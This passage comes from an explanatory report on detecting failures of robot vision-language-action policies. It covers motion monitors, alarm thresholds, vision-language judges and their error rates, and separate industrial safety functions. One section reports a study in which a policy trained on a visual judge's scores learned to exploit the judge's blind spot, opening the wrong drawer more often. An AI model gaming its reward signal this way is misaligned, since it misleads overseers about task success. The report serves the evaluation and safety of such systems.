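The two results are compatible because the AUROC compares single time steps, while an operator deals with whole rollouts. The warnings were active in only 2.63 percent of time steps, but a rollout has hundreds of steps, each with another chance of a false alarm. Setting the threshold from the highest score in each successful rollout, as in conformal calibration, avoids the mistake of judging false alarms by the step instead of by the rollout.

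### Different policies fail with different motions

A monitor that works on one type of policy may be useless on another. *How VLAs Fail Differently* (Gupta, 2026) tested this on three policies in simulation, using SafeContract, a program that reads only the motions a policy outputs, not its hidden states. VQ-BeT builds its motions from a learned list of discrete codes, while a diffusion policy and ACT output continuous values. VQ-BeT and the diffusion policy pushed a block across a surface, and ACT passed a cube between two arms. The table gives the AUROC of three signals, each computed over the whole rollout.

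| Signal | VQ-BeT | Diffusion policy | ACT |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often the motion reverses direction | 0.93 | 0.79 | 0.91 |
| Jerk, or how abruptly acceleration changes | 0.88 | 0.41 | 0.69 |
| Number of motions above a speed limit | 0.69 | 0.41 | 0.52 |

Gupta attributes the differences in jerk to how each policy generates motion. VQ-BeT switches between discrete codes, which makes the arm jump, and its failures were jerky and oscillating. A diffusion policy smooths out such jumps as it removes noise, so its failures tended to be smooth motions that stalled. ACT's motions are smooth within a chunk but can jump slightly between chunks.

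The explanation is plausible, but ACT performed a different task from the other two, so the task may account for some of its results. The samples were also small, with 100 rollouts for the block and 50 for the cube. Gupta concludes that no single monitor works for every policy, yet counting reversals worked fairly well on all three. A robot that keeps changing direction is probably not making progress, whatever network controls it. Because the signals cover complete rollouts, the results don't show whether a warning would come in time.

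The poor results for speed matter because, according to Gupta, speed checks are the most common safety mechanism in the software that runs these policies. A speed limit can still make a collision less harmful, but it is a poor indicator of whether the robot is completing its task.

π0, which generates continuous motions by flow matching, seems to fit this pattern of dependence on the policy. *SentryVLA* (2026) found that scores based on the probabilities of output tokens were weak predictors of its failures, while unsteady motions were a better sign.

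Even a new version of the same policy can make a monitor less accurate. *Streaming Failure Forecasting* (Jadhav, Beriwala and colleagues, 2026) replayed 434 recorded runs of four VLAs on real arms, switching without warning to another task and the policy version trained for it. The monitors' average AUROC was 0.62 on the original task and 0.536 after the switch. Adjusting the alarm threshold can't fix this, because the threshold doesn't affect which runs score higher. However, these monitors were already weak before the switch, having learned from only ten runs each, and the one for π0 didn't get worse.

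Jadhav and colleagues therefore refit the monitor's last layer after every rollout, using its outcome. After the switch, this raised the average AUROC to 0.656. The refitted monitor was no better than the old one in the first ten runs, and it was worse before the switch, when there was nothing new to learn. Refitting also requires someone to check whether each rollout succeeded.

### What unsteady motion reveals about successes

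Signals of this kind can also provide information that a success rate leaves out. A rollout counts as a success whether the robot grasps the object cleanly or drops it twice first. In *Evaluating Uncertainty and Quality of Visual Language Action-enabled Robots* (Valle, Lu and colleagues, 2025), engineers rated 908 successful simulated rollouts of OpenVLA, π0 and SpatialVLA. They rated 404 as high quality and 307 as low quality, for reasons such as repeated drops or collisions. π0 succeeded at picking up objects 161 times and SpatialVLA 191 times, but only 51 of π0's successes were high quality, compared with 132 of SpatialVLA's.

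Valle and colleagues compared these ratings with eight measures of the policy's uncertainty and five of its motion quality. One of the best measures was how much the commanded velocity changed from step to step. Its rank correlation with poor ratings was 0.83 when π0 picked up objects, but only 0.08 when π0 put objects into a container. The correlation was moderate or strong in eight of the 12 combinations of policy and task.

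The correlations partly result from the rating guide, which described a high-quality pick as direct and without hesitation. The measures also missed things the engineers cared about. When the task was to move one object near another, the engineers marked a rollout down if the object ended up in the wrong orientation, which could mean a spilled bottle. Excluding such rollouts raised π0's correlation from 0.13 to 0.66.

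A team choosing between two versions of the invented arm's policy could use these measures to see which one fumbles more, even if both succeed on 96 percent of picks. But the measures would make a poor alarm, because unsteady motion often ends in success. When π0's low-quality successes at picking up objects were compared with its failures, the success had the less steady motion in 66 percent of comparisons. An alarm for unsteadiness would often interrupt a robot that was about to recover.

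### Thresholds that stop working

Conformal calibration assumes that new successful runs resemble the ones used for calibration. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) lists hardware wear, sensor drift and changes in operator behavior among the reasons this often isn't true in deployment.

The scores can shift in either direction. Suppose the highest scores from the invented arm's successes and failures follow two bell curves of equal width, and the threshold gives 5 percent false alarms and 80 percent detection. If new lighting raises every score by one standard deviation, false alarms rise to 26 percent, which the operators will soon notice. If it lowers every score by the same amount, false alarms drop to 0.4 percent, and the operators may well think the monitor has improved, although detection has dropped to 44 percent.

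Podolinsky and colleagues tested thresholds in 14 simulated experiments with GR00T N1.7, each of which kept some tasks out of both training and calibration. With thresholds set by the usual rank formula to allow at most 15 percent false alarms, the average false-alarm rate on the unseen tasks was 25.8 percent. At that rate, the invented arm's 960 successes a shift would trigger 248 false alarms instead of at most 144.

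Their own monitor, VLA-TuG, uses a stricter method called Learn-then-Test. Engineers set a maximum false-alarm rate and a minimum share of failures that the monitor must catch by the time they become apparent. The method tests many thresholds on a calibration set of labeled successes and failures, and accepts only those with strong evidence that they meet both limits. The chance of accepting a bad threshold is at most 10 percent if new rollouts resemble the calibration set. If no threshold passes, the engineers learn before deployment that the monitor can't meet their limits.

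With false-alarm limits from 15 to 50 percent, VLA-TuG found no acceptable threshold in 4 to 7 of the 14 experiments. Where it found one, false alarms on unseen tasks stayed within the limit in 40 to 86 percent of experiments, depending on the limit. The 86 percent is six experiments out of seven. The paper's headline comparison is between that figure and at most 21 percent for older calibration methods, but its detailed results include 29 percent for one of them.

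Much of the improvement seems to come from caution. With the 15 percent limit, VLA-TuG's accepted thresholds caught 27 percent of failures in time on unseen tasks, compared with 51 percent for the rank formula. The guarantee was also very weak. The highest detection rate the method could guarantee together with this limit, in at least half of the experiments, was 15 percent, about what random alarms in 15 percent of rollouts would achieve.

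Podolinsky and colleagues also calculate from their limits that at least 58 to 71 percent of warnings should be correct. That share depends on how often the policy fails, and more than half of their calibration rollouts were failures. The 71 percent figure comes from limits of at most 20 percent false alarms and at least 35 percent detection. With the same limits, the guaranteed share for the invented arm, which fails less often, would be only 7 percent.

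VLA-TuG's training may be more useful than its guarantees. VLA-TuG learns from a failed rollout only up to the point where the failure becomes apparent, whereas SAFE learns from the whole rollout. Podolinsky and colleagues used a vision-language model to mark that point. On tasks that required a skill missing from the training data, VLA-TuG caught 39 percent of failures in time, averaged over false-alarm rates up to 40 percent. The better version of SAFE caught 30 percent, and VLA-TuG caught 22 percent when trained on whole failed rollouts. On a real arm, the advantage nearly disappeared (26 percent compared with 25), and random alarms would catch about 20 percent.

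The vision-language model also sorted the failures into ten types, such as a missed grasp or the wrong object, and VLA-TuG learned to predict the type. This could help the robot choose between retrying and calling someone. On new tasks, the correct type was among VLA-TuG's top three guesses 60 percent of the time, compared with 43 percent for random guessing. These predictions can serve as a hint, but they are not accurate enough to decide automatically whether the robot should continue.

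### Failures that look normal

Failures are hardest to detect when the policy does the wrong thing smoothly in a familiar scene. Suppose the hypothetical arm is instructed to leave one type of bracket in the bin, but it picks up that type and sets it neatly in the tray. Such a confident failure shows few of the signs that internal monitors measure. The table gives the likely result for each kind of signal.

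| Signal | Likely result in a confident failure |
|---|---|
| Scatter among samples from one network | Low, because every sample is the same wrong motion |
| Conflict between successive chunks | Low, because the plan doesn't change |
| Jerk and reversals | Low, because the motion is smooth |
| Distance from the training features | Low, because the scene is familiar |
| Estimated progress | Probably normal, because the motions follow the usual sequence |
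| Disagreement between networks | High only if the networks learned different behavior |
| Classifier trained on failures | High only if it learned from similar failures |
| Separate check of the objects against the instruction | High, if the check identifies the objects correctly |

*Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Lee and Har, 2026) describes a robot controlled by π0.5 that grasped a bowl correctly but put it where the plate had been in training, although the plate was now somewhere else. Lee and Har tried to detect such failures by comparing the policy's motions with those of copies with slightly altered weights. Römer and colleagues also tested this approach.

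On one group of tasks with moved objects, where π0.5 succeeded only 21 percent of the time, scatter among samples had an AUROC of 0.484, no better than chance. The altered networks reached 0.640, which is still weak. But on the group of tasks that included the bowl, both methods worked very well, with AUROCs of 0.943 and 0.961. So a policy that repeats a memorized motion doesn't always show low uncertainty on internal monitors, and it is hard to predict when it will.

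Some of Valle and colleagues' results are more worrying because they reverse the usual relation. When OpenVLA had to move one object near another, its failures were steadier than its successes in about 70 percent of comparisons. Measuring whether the gripper kept getting closer to the right object and then to the goal separated successes from failures much better, in 88 to 99 percent of comparisons. But this measure used exact positions supplied by the simulator. On a real robot, a separate vision system would have to locate the object and the goal, and it could make the same mistake as the policy.

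Confident failures are more common in some tasks than in others. In the simulated tasks of Podolinsky and colleagues, 37 percent of GR00T's failures involved the wrong object. On their real arm, wrong-object failures made up about 1 percent and failed grasps 57 percent. Not every wrong-object failure is a confident one, but these figures suggest that a detection rate measured on one set of tasks may not apply to another.

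The detection rate can also fall when the policy improves. Suppose 34 of the invented arm's 40 failures are fumbled grasps, of which the monitor catches 31, and the other 6 are confident failures, of which it catches 1. The detection rate is then 80 percent, as before. Further training reduces the fumbled grasps to 4 a shift but leaves the confident failures unchanged. The monitor now catches only about 46 percent of the 10 remaining failures, although it detects each kind as well as it did before.

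### What a quiet monitor means

If a monitor rarely raises an alarm, the policy may be working well, or the monitor may be missing its failures. The number of warnings alone can't settle which. If a share $q$ of rollouts draws a warning, the failure rate is

$$p = \frac{q - f}{d - f}$$

With the original detection rate of 80 percent and false-alarm rate of 10 percent, 128 warnings in 1,000 picks imply 40 failures. If the detection rate in the new plant is only 30 percent, the same 128 warnings imply 140 failures. If the detection rate is still 80 percent but the false-alarm rate is 12.8 percent, they imply no failures.

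The people running the arm therefore have to measure, in the operating domain, how many failures the monitor misses. They have to check the outcomes of quiet picks, which drew no warning, as well as those that drew one. If they check 300 randomly chosen quiet picks and find no failure, the rule of three supports a failure rate of at most 1 in 100 among quiet picks. Measuring the detection rate, the share of failures the monitor catches, takes longer because it requires a sample of failures. If they check every pick in a shift and find that the monitor caught 32 of 40 failures, the 95 percent interval for the detection rate runs from 65 to 90 percent. An arm that fails once a shift would need 40 shifts to produce as many failures.

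Until they have these numbers, they can't infer anything about the failure rate from the absence of an alarm. Once they have them, they can. With the original rates, 8 of the 872 picks without an alarm fail, or 0.9 percent, compared with 4 percent of all picks.

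## Visual checks by people and by vision-language models

Checking whether a pick really succeeded usually means looking at the tray or a recording. Someone watching a recording of the invented arm can also see what a success count leaves out: how close a success came to failure, whether the arm scraped the tray or passed too near a worker's hand, and whether it picked the right type of bracket.

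Watching a rollout can also show that it was wrongly counted as a success. *PROVE* (2026) introduces an automatic evaluator for mobile robots and compares it with a benchmark's built-in success checks, using 6,500 rollouts of each of four policies. The built-in checks reported success rates 12 to 40 percentage points higher than the new evaluator did. Annotators reviewed all 8,677 disagreements without seeing either verdict and sided with the new evaluator in 95 percent of cases. One policy's success rate fell from 70 to 40 percent, which moved it from second place to last.

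A camera can't measure force or show what the gripper or the part hides. If a robot arm presses a bracket into its slot hard enough to crack it underneath, the final image may look perfect. A part that slips by a millimeter between the gripper's fingers may also leave no visible trace.

*How Visible Are Silent Manipulation Failures?* (Bedi, 2026) tested failure detectors on simulated two-armed robots that handed over a cube or inserted a peg, and whose own checks sometimes wrongly reported success. A detector that used only joint velocities caught 65 percent of the failed insertions that had been reported as successes, while one that used the final camera image caught 94 percent. For the cube, both caught at least 97 percent. The simulation made detection easier for both, since the joint readings had no noise and the image detector could find the object by its color. Visual judges do much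 worse on recordings of real assembly.

People are usually the best available judges, but they would need eight hours to watch one shift of the hypothetical arm at normal speed. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026) surveyed about 150 ways of judging robot behavior and found that judgments tend to become less credible as they get easier to obtain and more frequent. Human judgments come closest to what the task is meant to achieve, though they can be subjective or inconsistent.

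### Demonstration videos

Companies often present a new robot with a video of it doing something well. For example, Google published a demonstration of a Spot robot fetching a snack on command with its ER 2 model, but did not report the number of attempts.

If a company keeps filming until the robot succeeds, it will get a clip to publish whether the robot succeeds 99 percent of the time or 5 percent, though at 5 percent it will need 20 attempts on average. The clip is therefore evidence, at most, that the robot can do the task, and only if nobody was controlling it remotely.

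A long, uncut recording is better evidence, but it can still mislead if the company chooses which recording to publish. The invented arm makes 125 picks an hour. If it succeeds 98 percent of the time, it has an 8 percent chance of getting through an hour without a failure. A company that films ten separate hours has a 57 percent chance of getting at least one hour without a failure to publish. Viewers can estimate a success rate only if the company decides beforehand what to record and then publishes all of it, or at least reports every attempt.

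### How a vision-language model judges a rollout

In the simplest setup, the model receives the instruction and one image, and answers whether the task is done. One image often isn't enough. When Agia used GPT-4o to watch simulated robots closing a box, it raised a false alarm in every successful rollout with single images and in 9 percent of them with video.

*Guardian* (Pacaud, Garcia and colleagues, 2025) judges each step of a task by comparing images from before and after it. It describes both sets of images, reasons about what changed, and then gives a verdict. This takes about four seconds. Its accuracy on completed steps rose from 72 percent with a single camera view to 83 percent with separate images from several cameras.

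Training a vision-language model to judge robot attempts requires examples of failure, but most robot recordings show successes. Pacaud and colleagues created failures by modifying successful examples. In a simulator, they altered the robot's motions, for instance so that the gripper didn't close. For real recordings, they changed the instruction, or replaced the last image with the first so that nothing seemed to have happened.

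In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) trained a model to score the outcome of a task from a whole video, on a scale from 1 (no relevant change) to 5 (every requirement met). They created examples of failure by changing the instructions, and examples of partial completion by cutting videos short. A score of 4 means the robot missed one minor requirement, so testers have to decide whether that counts as a success.

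The model also needs the success criteria. Li, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *When the World Is the Test Suite*, cite an analysis in which about a quarter of failed rollouts involved a success condition that the instruction didn't mention, or a check that contradicted the instruction. For the invented arm, the model would need the assigned slot and the 29-second limit as well as the instruction "put the bracket in the tray".

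Other judges estimate progress throughout the rollout, which could help a robot decide when to retry or move on. But these estimates can track something other than progress. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026) gives the example of a robot that sweeps a rag across a table and leaves the stain. A score based on motion, elapsed time or resemblance to successful videos would still rise. *Dream2Reward* (2026) reports that progress estimates often stay high when a robot drops the object or stalls near the end.

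Google's ER 2, released in July 2026, is one of the newest models for this work. It sorted video frames into five levels of progress with 57.4 percent accuracy, where guessing would give 20 percent if the levels were equally common. It found the moment when something happens, such as when to stop pouring coffee, with 91.3 percent accuracy and an average error of 0.96 seconds. Google also reports that ER 2 detected success more accurately than the other models compared, but doesn't state how often it accepts a failure as a success. In the model card, *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), Google DeepMind tells users not to rely on the model for safety-critical work.

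### How often visual judges are wrong

A judge can accept a failure or reject a success, and a single accuracy figure doesn't show which it does more often. The table gives both error rates for four judges. *OSCAR* (2026) used a vision-language model to score videos and checked the scores against human labels on 100 real recordings. *FLORA* (2026) tested a judge on single moments instead of whole rollouts, so its error rates aren't directly comparable with the others.

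| Source | What the judge saw | Failures accepted | Successes rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pacaud and colleagues | Steps from four real and simulated test sets | 24 percent | 9 percent |
| *OSCAR* | 100 real videos | 10 percent | 34 percent |
| Agia | Simulated box closing | 23 percent | 9 percent |
| *FLORA* | 4,861 moments from 40 recordings | 47 percent | 11 percent |

If Guardian checked a shift in which the invented arm failed 40 times, it would flag about 117 attempts as failures, but 86 of those would be successes, and it would miss about 10 real failures. It would miss more if the arm mainly put brackets in the wrong place. Guardian caught 96 percent of failures in which nothing had changed, but only 61 percent of those in which the right object ended up in the wrong position or state. Pacaud and colleagues traced most of its errors to mistaken descriptions of the images and the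 rest to faulty reasoning.

The broadest comparison so far suggests that published accuracies often don't carry over to new settings. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested 13 judges on 2,197 attempts from 14 sources. The best, Gemini 3 Flash, had a balanced accuracy of 77 percent. The judges did well when a visible movement settled the outcome, but performed close to chance when success depended on contact. On real assembly tasks such as inserting and twisting parts, none exceeded 60 percent.

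All five judges trained specifically to detect robot failures did worse than the general models they were built from. RoboReward's larger version had a balanced accuracy of 62 percent, compared with 68 percent for its base model. Guardian almost tied with its base model overall, but fell about four points behind when Navasardyan and colleagues left out the two test sets made by Guardian's developers. RoboFAC-7B had a published accuracy of 81 percent, but 80 percent of the examples in that test were failures, so calling every example a failure would have scored almost as well. On a balanced set, RoboFAC-7B called nearly everything a failure.

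General models tended to make the opposite error, accepting failures as successes. Navasardyan and colleagues read some of the reasoning of Gemma 4, the best open model in the test, and found that it often mentioned a doubtful detail but still ended with the answer "success". In one video the robot dropped an apple on the way to a bowl, but the model described the apple as being in the bowl. *Robometer* (2026), which introduces another visual judge, similarly found that GPT-5-mini accepted many failed and flawed rollouts.

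Cropping the images to the part that decides the outcome raised Gemini's balanced accuracy by only 2.3 points. The comparison didn't include ER 2 or the strongest general models of late 2026, which may do better. It also used only images, although four of the sources included force or sound recordings, which might help detect the contact failures that the judges missed.

A judge that makes such errors can still be useful for training. Lee and colleagues used RoboReward's scores to further train a policy on a real robot arm. The policy's success rate at moving a toy monkey onto a towel rose from 5 to 50 percent, compared with 75 percent when a person scored the attempts. However, a judge that helps improve a poor policy may still be too inaccurate to measure the success rate of a good one.

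### Correcting a success rate for the judge's errors

If testers know how often a judge errs, they can correct the success rate it reports. Let $s$ be its sensitivity, the share of real successes it accepts, and $c$ its specificity, the share of real failures it rejects. If the true success rate is $p$, the judged rate is

$$J = s\,p + (1-c)(1-p)$$

The first term counts successes that the judge accepts, and the second counts failures that it accepts by mistake. Solving for $p$ gives

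$$p = \frac{J + c - 1}{s + c - 1}$$

Suppose the hypothetical arm attempts 1,000 picks in a shift and succeeds on 900, and the judge has a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.80. The judge accepts 855 of the 900 successes and 20 of the 100 failures, so the judged success rate is 87.5 percent. The correction gives $(0.875 + 0.80 - 1)/(0.95 + 0.80 - 1) = 0.675/0.75$, or 90 percent, which is the true rate.

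In practice, testers have to estimate sensitivity and specificity, and their estimates will be slightly off. The next table shows how many failures per 1,000 picks the correction would then give.

| Values used in the correction | True success rate 90 percent | True success rate 99 percent |
|---|---|---|
| Correct values (sensitivity 0.95, specificity 0.80) | 100 | 10 |
| Specificity 0.75 | 107 | 11 |
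| Specificity 0.85 | 94 | 9 |
| Sensitivity 0.94 | 88 | Less than zero |
| Sensitivity 0.96 | 112 | 23 |

When failures are rare, an error in the estimated specificity does little harm because it affects only the few failed picks, but an error in the estimated sensitivity affects nearly every pick. At a true success rate of 99 percent, overestimating sensitivity by one percentage point more than doubles the estimated number of failures, and underestimating it by one point gives an impossible success rate above 100 percent. Many papers on failure detection count a detected failure as the positive result, which swaps the two terms, so in those papers the more harmful error is the one in specificity.

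Measuring a sensitivity of 0.95 to within one percentage point takes about 1,800 successes labeled by people. Published checks are much smaller. The judge in *OSCAR* accepted 33 of 50 successes and would report a success rate of 64 percent for an arm that succeeds 96 percent of the time. Correcting for the measured sensitivity of 0.66 recovers the 96 percent. But with only 50 successes checked, the true sensitivity could be 0.70, and correcting for that would give 90 percent.

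For a good policy, the judge is probably more useful for choosing which recordings people should watch. If the invented arm fails on 10 of 1,000 picks, the judge in the worked example rejects about 58, including 8 of the failures. A person can review those in half an hour. The other two failures are among the 942 accepted picks, so people also need to check a random sample of these, much as Toyota had a second group rescore its rollouts. Testers could also apply the paired-trial correction described earlier for simulators, using the judge's verdicts in place of the simulated results.

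### Sentinel

Sentinel, introduced by Agia and colleagues in 2024 and discussed again in Agia's 2026 dissertation, combines a visual judge with a monitor of the policy's motions because the two catch different failures. Some policies fail erratically, for example by switching back and forth between two plans, while others move steadily but make no progress or do the wrong thing.

STAC, the part of Sentinel that detects erratic behavior, compares successive plans for the same future moments. VLA-FAIL, described earlier, compares one action chunk with the next. STAC draws many chunks each time the policy runs and compares the two whole sets. If half the plans go left around an obstacle and half go right, both now and a moment later, the sets match and the score stays low. If nearly all go left and then nearly all go right, the score jumps. STAC adds up these differences during the rollout:

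$$\eta = \sum_{i=0}^{j-1} D\bigl(P_i^{\text{old}},\,P_{i+1}^{\text{new}}\bigr)$$

Here $j$ is the number of comparisons so far. $P_i^{\text{old}}$ is the distribution of planned motions from one run of the policy, and $P_{i+1}^{\text{new}}$ is the next run's distribution for the same moments. $D$ is a statistical distance that is close to zero when the two sets of samples are similar. STAC raises an alarm when the total exceeds a threshold that about 95 percent of successful rollouts stay below.

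Sentinel runs a vision-language model alongside STAC. The model receives the video so far, a description of the task, the elapsed time and the time limit. It reasons about whether the robot is making progress and outputs "ok" or "failure". It should catch an arm that never leaves its rest pose, which STAC would miss. Sentinel raises an alarm if either STAC or the model flags a failure.

Agia tested Sentinel on diffusion policies. In a simulated task where two robots had to close a box, STAC caught 99 percent of erratic failures and GPT-4o caught 77 percent. Together they caught all of them, but the false alarm rate rose from 6 percent with STAC alone to 13 percent. In familiar scenes, STAC raised its alarms after 7 seconds on average, compared with 21 seconds for GPT-4o.

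On simulated tasks where the policy mostly failed steadily rather than erratically, STAC caught only 44 percent of failures. Adding a vision-language model raised this to 93 percent but also increased the false-alarm rate by 7 percent. For erratic failures, STAC alone was slightly more accurate overall than the combination.

On a real robot pushing a chair, STAC detected 8 of 10 failures and GPT-4o detected 9. Together they detected all 10, with one false alarm in 10 successful rollouts. These results are encouraging, but the samples are small, so the 95 percent intervals are wide: 72 to 100 percent for the combined detection rate and 2 to 40 percent for the false-alarm rate. Agia set STAC's threshold from only 10 successful rollouts, too few for conformal calibration to guarantee a false-alarm rate of at most 5 percent.

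GPT-4o took 14 seconds on average to answer, about half the time the hypothetical arm has for a pick. That is fast enough to notice that an arm is stuck, but too slow to prevent a collision. Newer models are faster, and Google puts ER 2's delay at under a second. But speed wouldn't help with a confident failure. If the arm smoothly puts the wrong bracket in the tray, Sentinel catches the mistake only if the vision-language model recognizes the bracket.

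### When the judge makes the same mistake as the policy

A policy and its judge may both misread the same scene. If glare hides the edge of a bracket from the arm's only camera, a judge that uses this camera can't see the edge either. The policy and judge may also share weaknesses from pretraining, because many policies start out as vision-language models. If both confuse two similar brackets, the judge might give the policy a good mark despite the error.

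Nobody appears to have directly measured how often this happens, but Navasardyan and colleagues measured how much the judges' errors overlap with one another. In an average pair of judges, both were wrong on 28 percent of the attempts that at least one got wrong. The overlap was higher among three Qwen models of different sizes, at 36 to 46 percent, but higher still for some unrelated pairs. A majority vote of the three best judges scored 78 percent, compared with 76 percent for the best one alone. If their errors had been independent, the vote should have scored roughly 83 percent. So judges do seem to share some blind spots, but we can't tell from these figures whether policies share them too.

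Shared errors would also make the correction formula inaccurate. Suppose the judge's specificity is 0.90 on staged failures, but it rejects only 60 percent of the invented arm's failures. If the arm fails on 100 of 1,000 picks and the judge's sensitivity is 0.95, the corrected estimate is 65 failures rather than the actual 100. Testers should therefore measure specificity on failures of the policy they are judging. Comparing that specificity with the one for staged failures in the same scenes would also be a simple way to check for shared errors.

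*CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence that a policy can learn to exploit a judge's weaknesses. The study used Robometer's scores to train a policy to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. Those scores separated successes from failures fairly well overall (AUROC 0.85), but barely distinguished opening the right drawer from opening the wrong one (0.54). After training, a real arm opened the right drawer in 18 percent of trials, up from 11, but its wrong-drawer failures rose from 8 to 24 percent. When the policy was trained on the simulator's true outcomes instead, wrong-drawer failures stayed at about 10 percent.

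A team that trains a policy on a judge's scores shouldn't rely on the same judge to test it. A judge from a different model family with its own camera would probably share fewer errors with the first judge, and a sensor that doesn't use images would share fewer still. For the invented arm, a scale under the tray could confirm that a bracket has arrived and, if the bracket types differ enough in weight, that it is the right type.

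## Safety functions that work whatever the policy does

A scale under the tray can confirm that a bracket has arrived, but it can't protect a worker whose forearm is in the robot's way. Few developers can test a policy long enough to show that it hits people rarely enough, so engineers usually don't rely on the policy to prevent injuries. Instead, they build separate safety functions that have their own sensors and can slow or stop the arm whatever motion the policy outputs.

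### Stopping, keeping a distance and limiting force

A protective stop halts the robot when a sensor detects a person or an open gate. For the invented arm, the sensor could be a light curtain, a row of infrared beams in front of the bin. When a hand breaks a beam, a small safety controller brakes the arm and cuts power to its motors without involving the policy's computer. A broken cable has the same effect, so many faults stop the arm instead of leaving people unprotected. The European Union's new machinery safety law, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), requires moving parts to stop or be unable to start if a component of a protective device fails or is missing.

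Speed and separation monitoring lets the arm keep working while people are nearby. A laser scanner measures how far away the nearest person is, and the safety controller slows or stops the arm if the distance gets too short. In slightly simplified form, the required distance is

$$S = v_h\,(T_r + T_s) + v_r T_r + d_s + C$$

where $v_h$ is the person's speed, $v_r$ the arm's speed toward the person, $T_r$ the time the system takes to react, and $T_s$ and $d_s$ the time and distance the arm needs to stop. $C$ allows for measuring errors and for a hand that reaches in before the scanner detects it. If the system doesn't measure the person's speed, engineers assume 1.6 meters a second.

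Suppose the invented arm moves at 1 meter a second, the system reacts in 0.1 seconds, and the arm then stops within 0.3 seconds and 0.15 meters. If $C$ is 0.2 meters, the required distance is 1.09 meters. At a quarter of the speed and with the same deceleration, it is 0.51 meters. The controller also checks the arm's actual speed at the joints and stops the arm if the policy commands a faster motion.

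Force limits are for robots that may touch people. The robot measures motor currents or joint torques and stops when the contact force gets too high, or its motors are too weak to exceed the limit. In 2016 the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published limits for different parts of the body in a technical specification, ISO/TS 15066. For a forearm, they are 160 newtons for a sustained squeeze and twice that for a brief impact. Treating the forearm as a spring gives a maximum speed:

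$$v = \frac{F}{\sqrt{\mu k}}, \qquad \mu = \frac{m_H\, m_R}{m_H + m_R}$$

The speed limit is about 1.2 meters a second for $F = 320$ newtons, the specification's forearm stiffness $k$ of 40 newtons per millimeter and forearm mass $m_H$ of 2 kilograms, and an effective robot mass $m_R$ of 11 kilograms. Separate limits apply to pressure, because a bracket's sharp edge can cut at a force that would be harmless from a rounded arm. The permitted speed therefore depends on what the robot is holding.

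### Dangerous failures per hour

A safety function can itself fail. The standard ISO 13849-1 sorts safety functions into five performance levels by how often they are expected to fail dangerously, meaning in a way that leaves people unprotected.

| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour | One dangerous failure in |
|---|---|---|
| a | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10,000 to 100,000 hours |
| b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 100,000 to 330,000 hours |
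| c | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 330,000 to 1 million hours |
| d | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 1 to 10 million hours |
| e | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 10 to 100 million hours |

Engineers calculate these rates from the failure rates of the parts. If a relay has a mean time to dangerous failure of 30 years, or about 263,000 hours, it fails dangerously 3.8 times per million hours, which is level b. Two such relays in parallel circuits that check each other can reach level d. Either relay can stop the arm if the other fails, and the checks usually reveal the first failure before the second happens.

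This works because relays are simple and manufacturers have data on how large numbers of them wear out. A policy has no comparable parts with known failure rates. The calculation covers only random hardware failures. For software errors, there are instead rules about how developers write and test the software. The calculation also leaves out mistakes such as mounting a light curtain so low that people can reach over it.

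The policy's error rate hardly matters for hazards that a safety function covers. Suppose the invented arm's policy swings toward someone's forearm once an hour, and the protective stop fails dangerously once in 2 million hours. Contact can happen only after the stop has failed. If people repair the stop after the first accident, such accidents will average at most one per 2 million hours, however bad the policy is. Showing the same rate by running the policy without the stop would take 6 million hours with no hazardous event. The limit used earlier for the invented arm, one hazardous event per 10,000 hours, is only at the weak end of level a.

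ISO 10218 is the main safety standard for industrial robots. Part 1 (ISO, 2025) covers the robot as an incomplete machine, without a particular task. It requires safe design, safeguards such as emergency and protective stops, and information for users. Part 2 covers the complete installation, including the gripper, the parts and the people nearby, and now contains the 2016 guidance on force limits. The previous edition generally required safety functions to meet performance level d. The 2025 edition sets requirements for individual safety functions, and these are lower for small, slow and weak robots. Neither part sets a minimum success rate for the robot's task, so an arm that drops a quarter of the parts it picks up could still comply.

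### Verifying a small part of the network

A protective stop interrupts the work. *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (Corsi, Kim and Fox, 2026) describes FEARL, a design meant to let a robot avoid collisions and keep moving. Programs can check a neural network's behavior over a whole range of inputs, but only for networks far smaller than a VLA, so FEARL splits the policy in two. A large network processes the images and the instruction and condenses them into a short list of numbers $z$, each between −1 and 1. A small network with two layers of 32 units then chooses the motion from $z$ and simple sensor readings $s$, such as laser distances.

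The verification program checks rules of the form

$$s \in R \;\Rightarrow\; \pi_S(s, z) \notin Y_{\text{unsafe}} \quad \text{for every possible } z$$

where $\pi_S$ is the small network. For example, if the laser readings show an obstacle just ahead, the network must not choose "forward", whatever $z$ is. The rule then holds even if the large network has completely misread the scene. Where the program can't certify the small network, another program called a shield checks each motion during operation and replaces unsafe ones.

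Corsi and colleagues tested this on simulated robots that drove or walked to a target. There were no violations with the shield on.

| Robot and large network | Certified share of inputs | Violations without shield | Success without shield | Success with shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indoor robot, custom network | 78.9 percent | 1.3 percent | 73.1 percent | 71.3 percent |
| Indoor robot, SmolVLA | 91.2 percent | 2.7 percent | 80.1 percent | 68.2 percent |
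| Four-legged outdoor robot | 82.7 percent | 1.6 percent | 89.6 percent | 87.2 percent |

The SmolVLA version had the largest certified share, but the shield also reduced its success rate the most. The certified share measures how many of the possible inputs are certified, regardless of how often the robot encounters them, so it is a poor guide to how much the shield will interfere.

A real indoor robot had no collisions in 18 runs with the shield and a collision rate of 27.8 percent without it. Its success rate was 61.1 percent either way. This is encouraging, but 18 runs without a collision are compatible with a true collision rate of up to 15 percent.

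The mathematical guarantee is also much weaker than a performance level. The verification program samples inputs, and in the simulated tests it allowed up to 0.5 percent of the certified region to be unsafe, with 99.99 percent confidence. Even if the indoor robot with the custom network encountered all inputs equally often, unsafe motions could make up $0.005 \times 0.789$, or about 0.4 percent, of its steps. At four steps a second, that would be up to 57 unsafe motions an hour, though the true number may well be zero.

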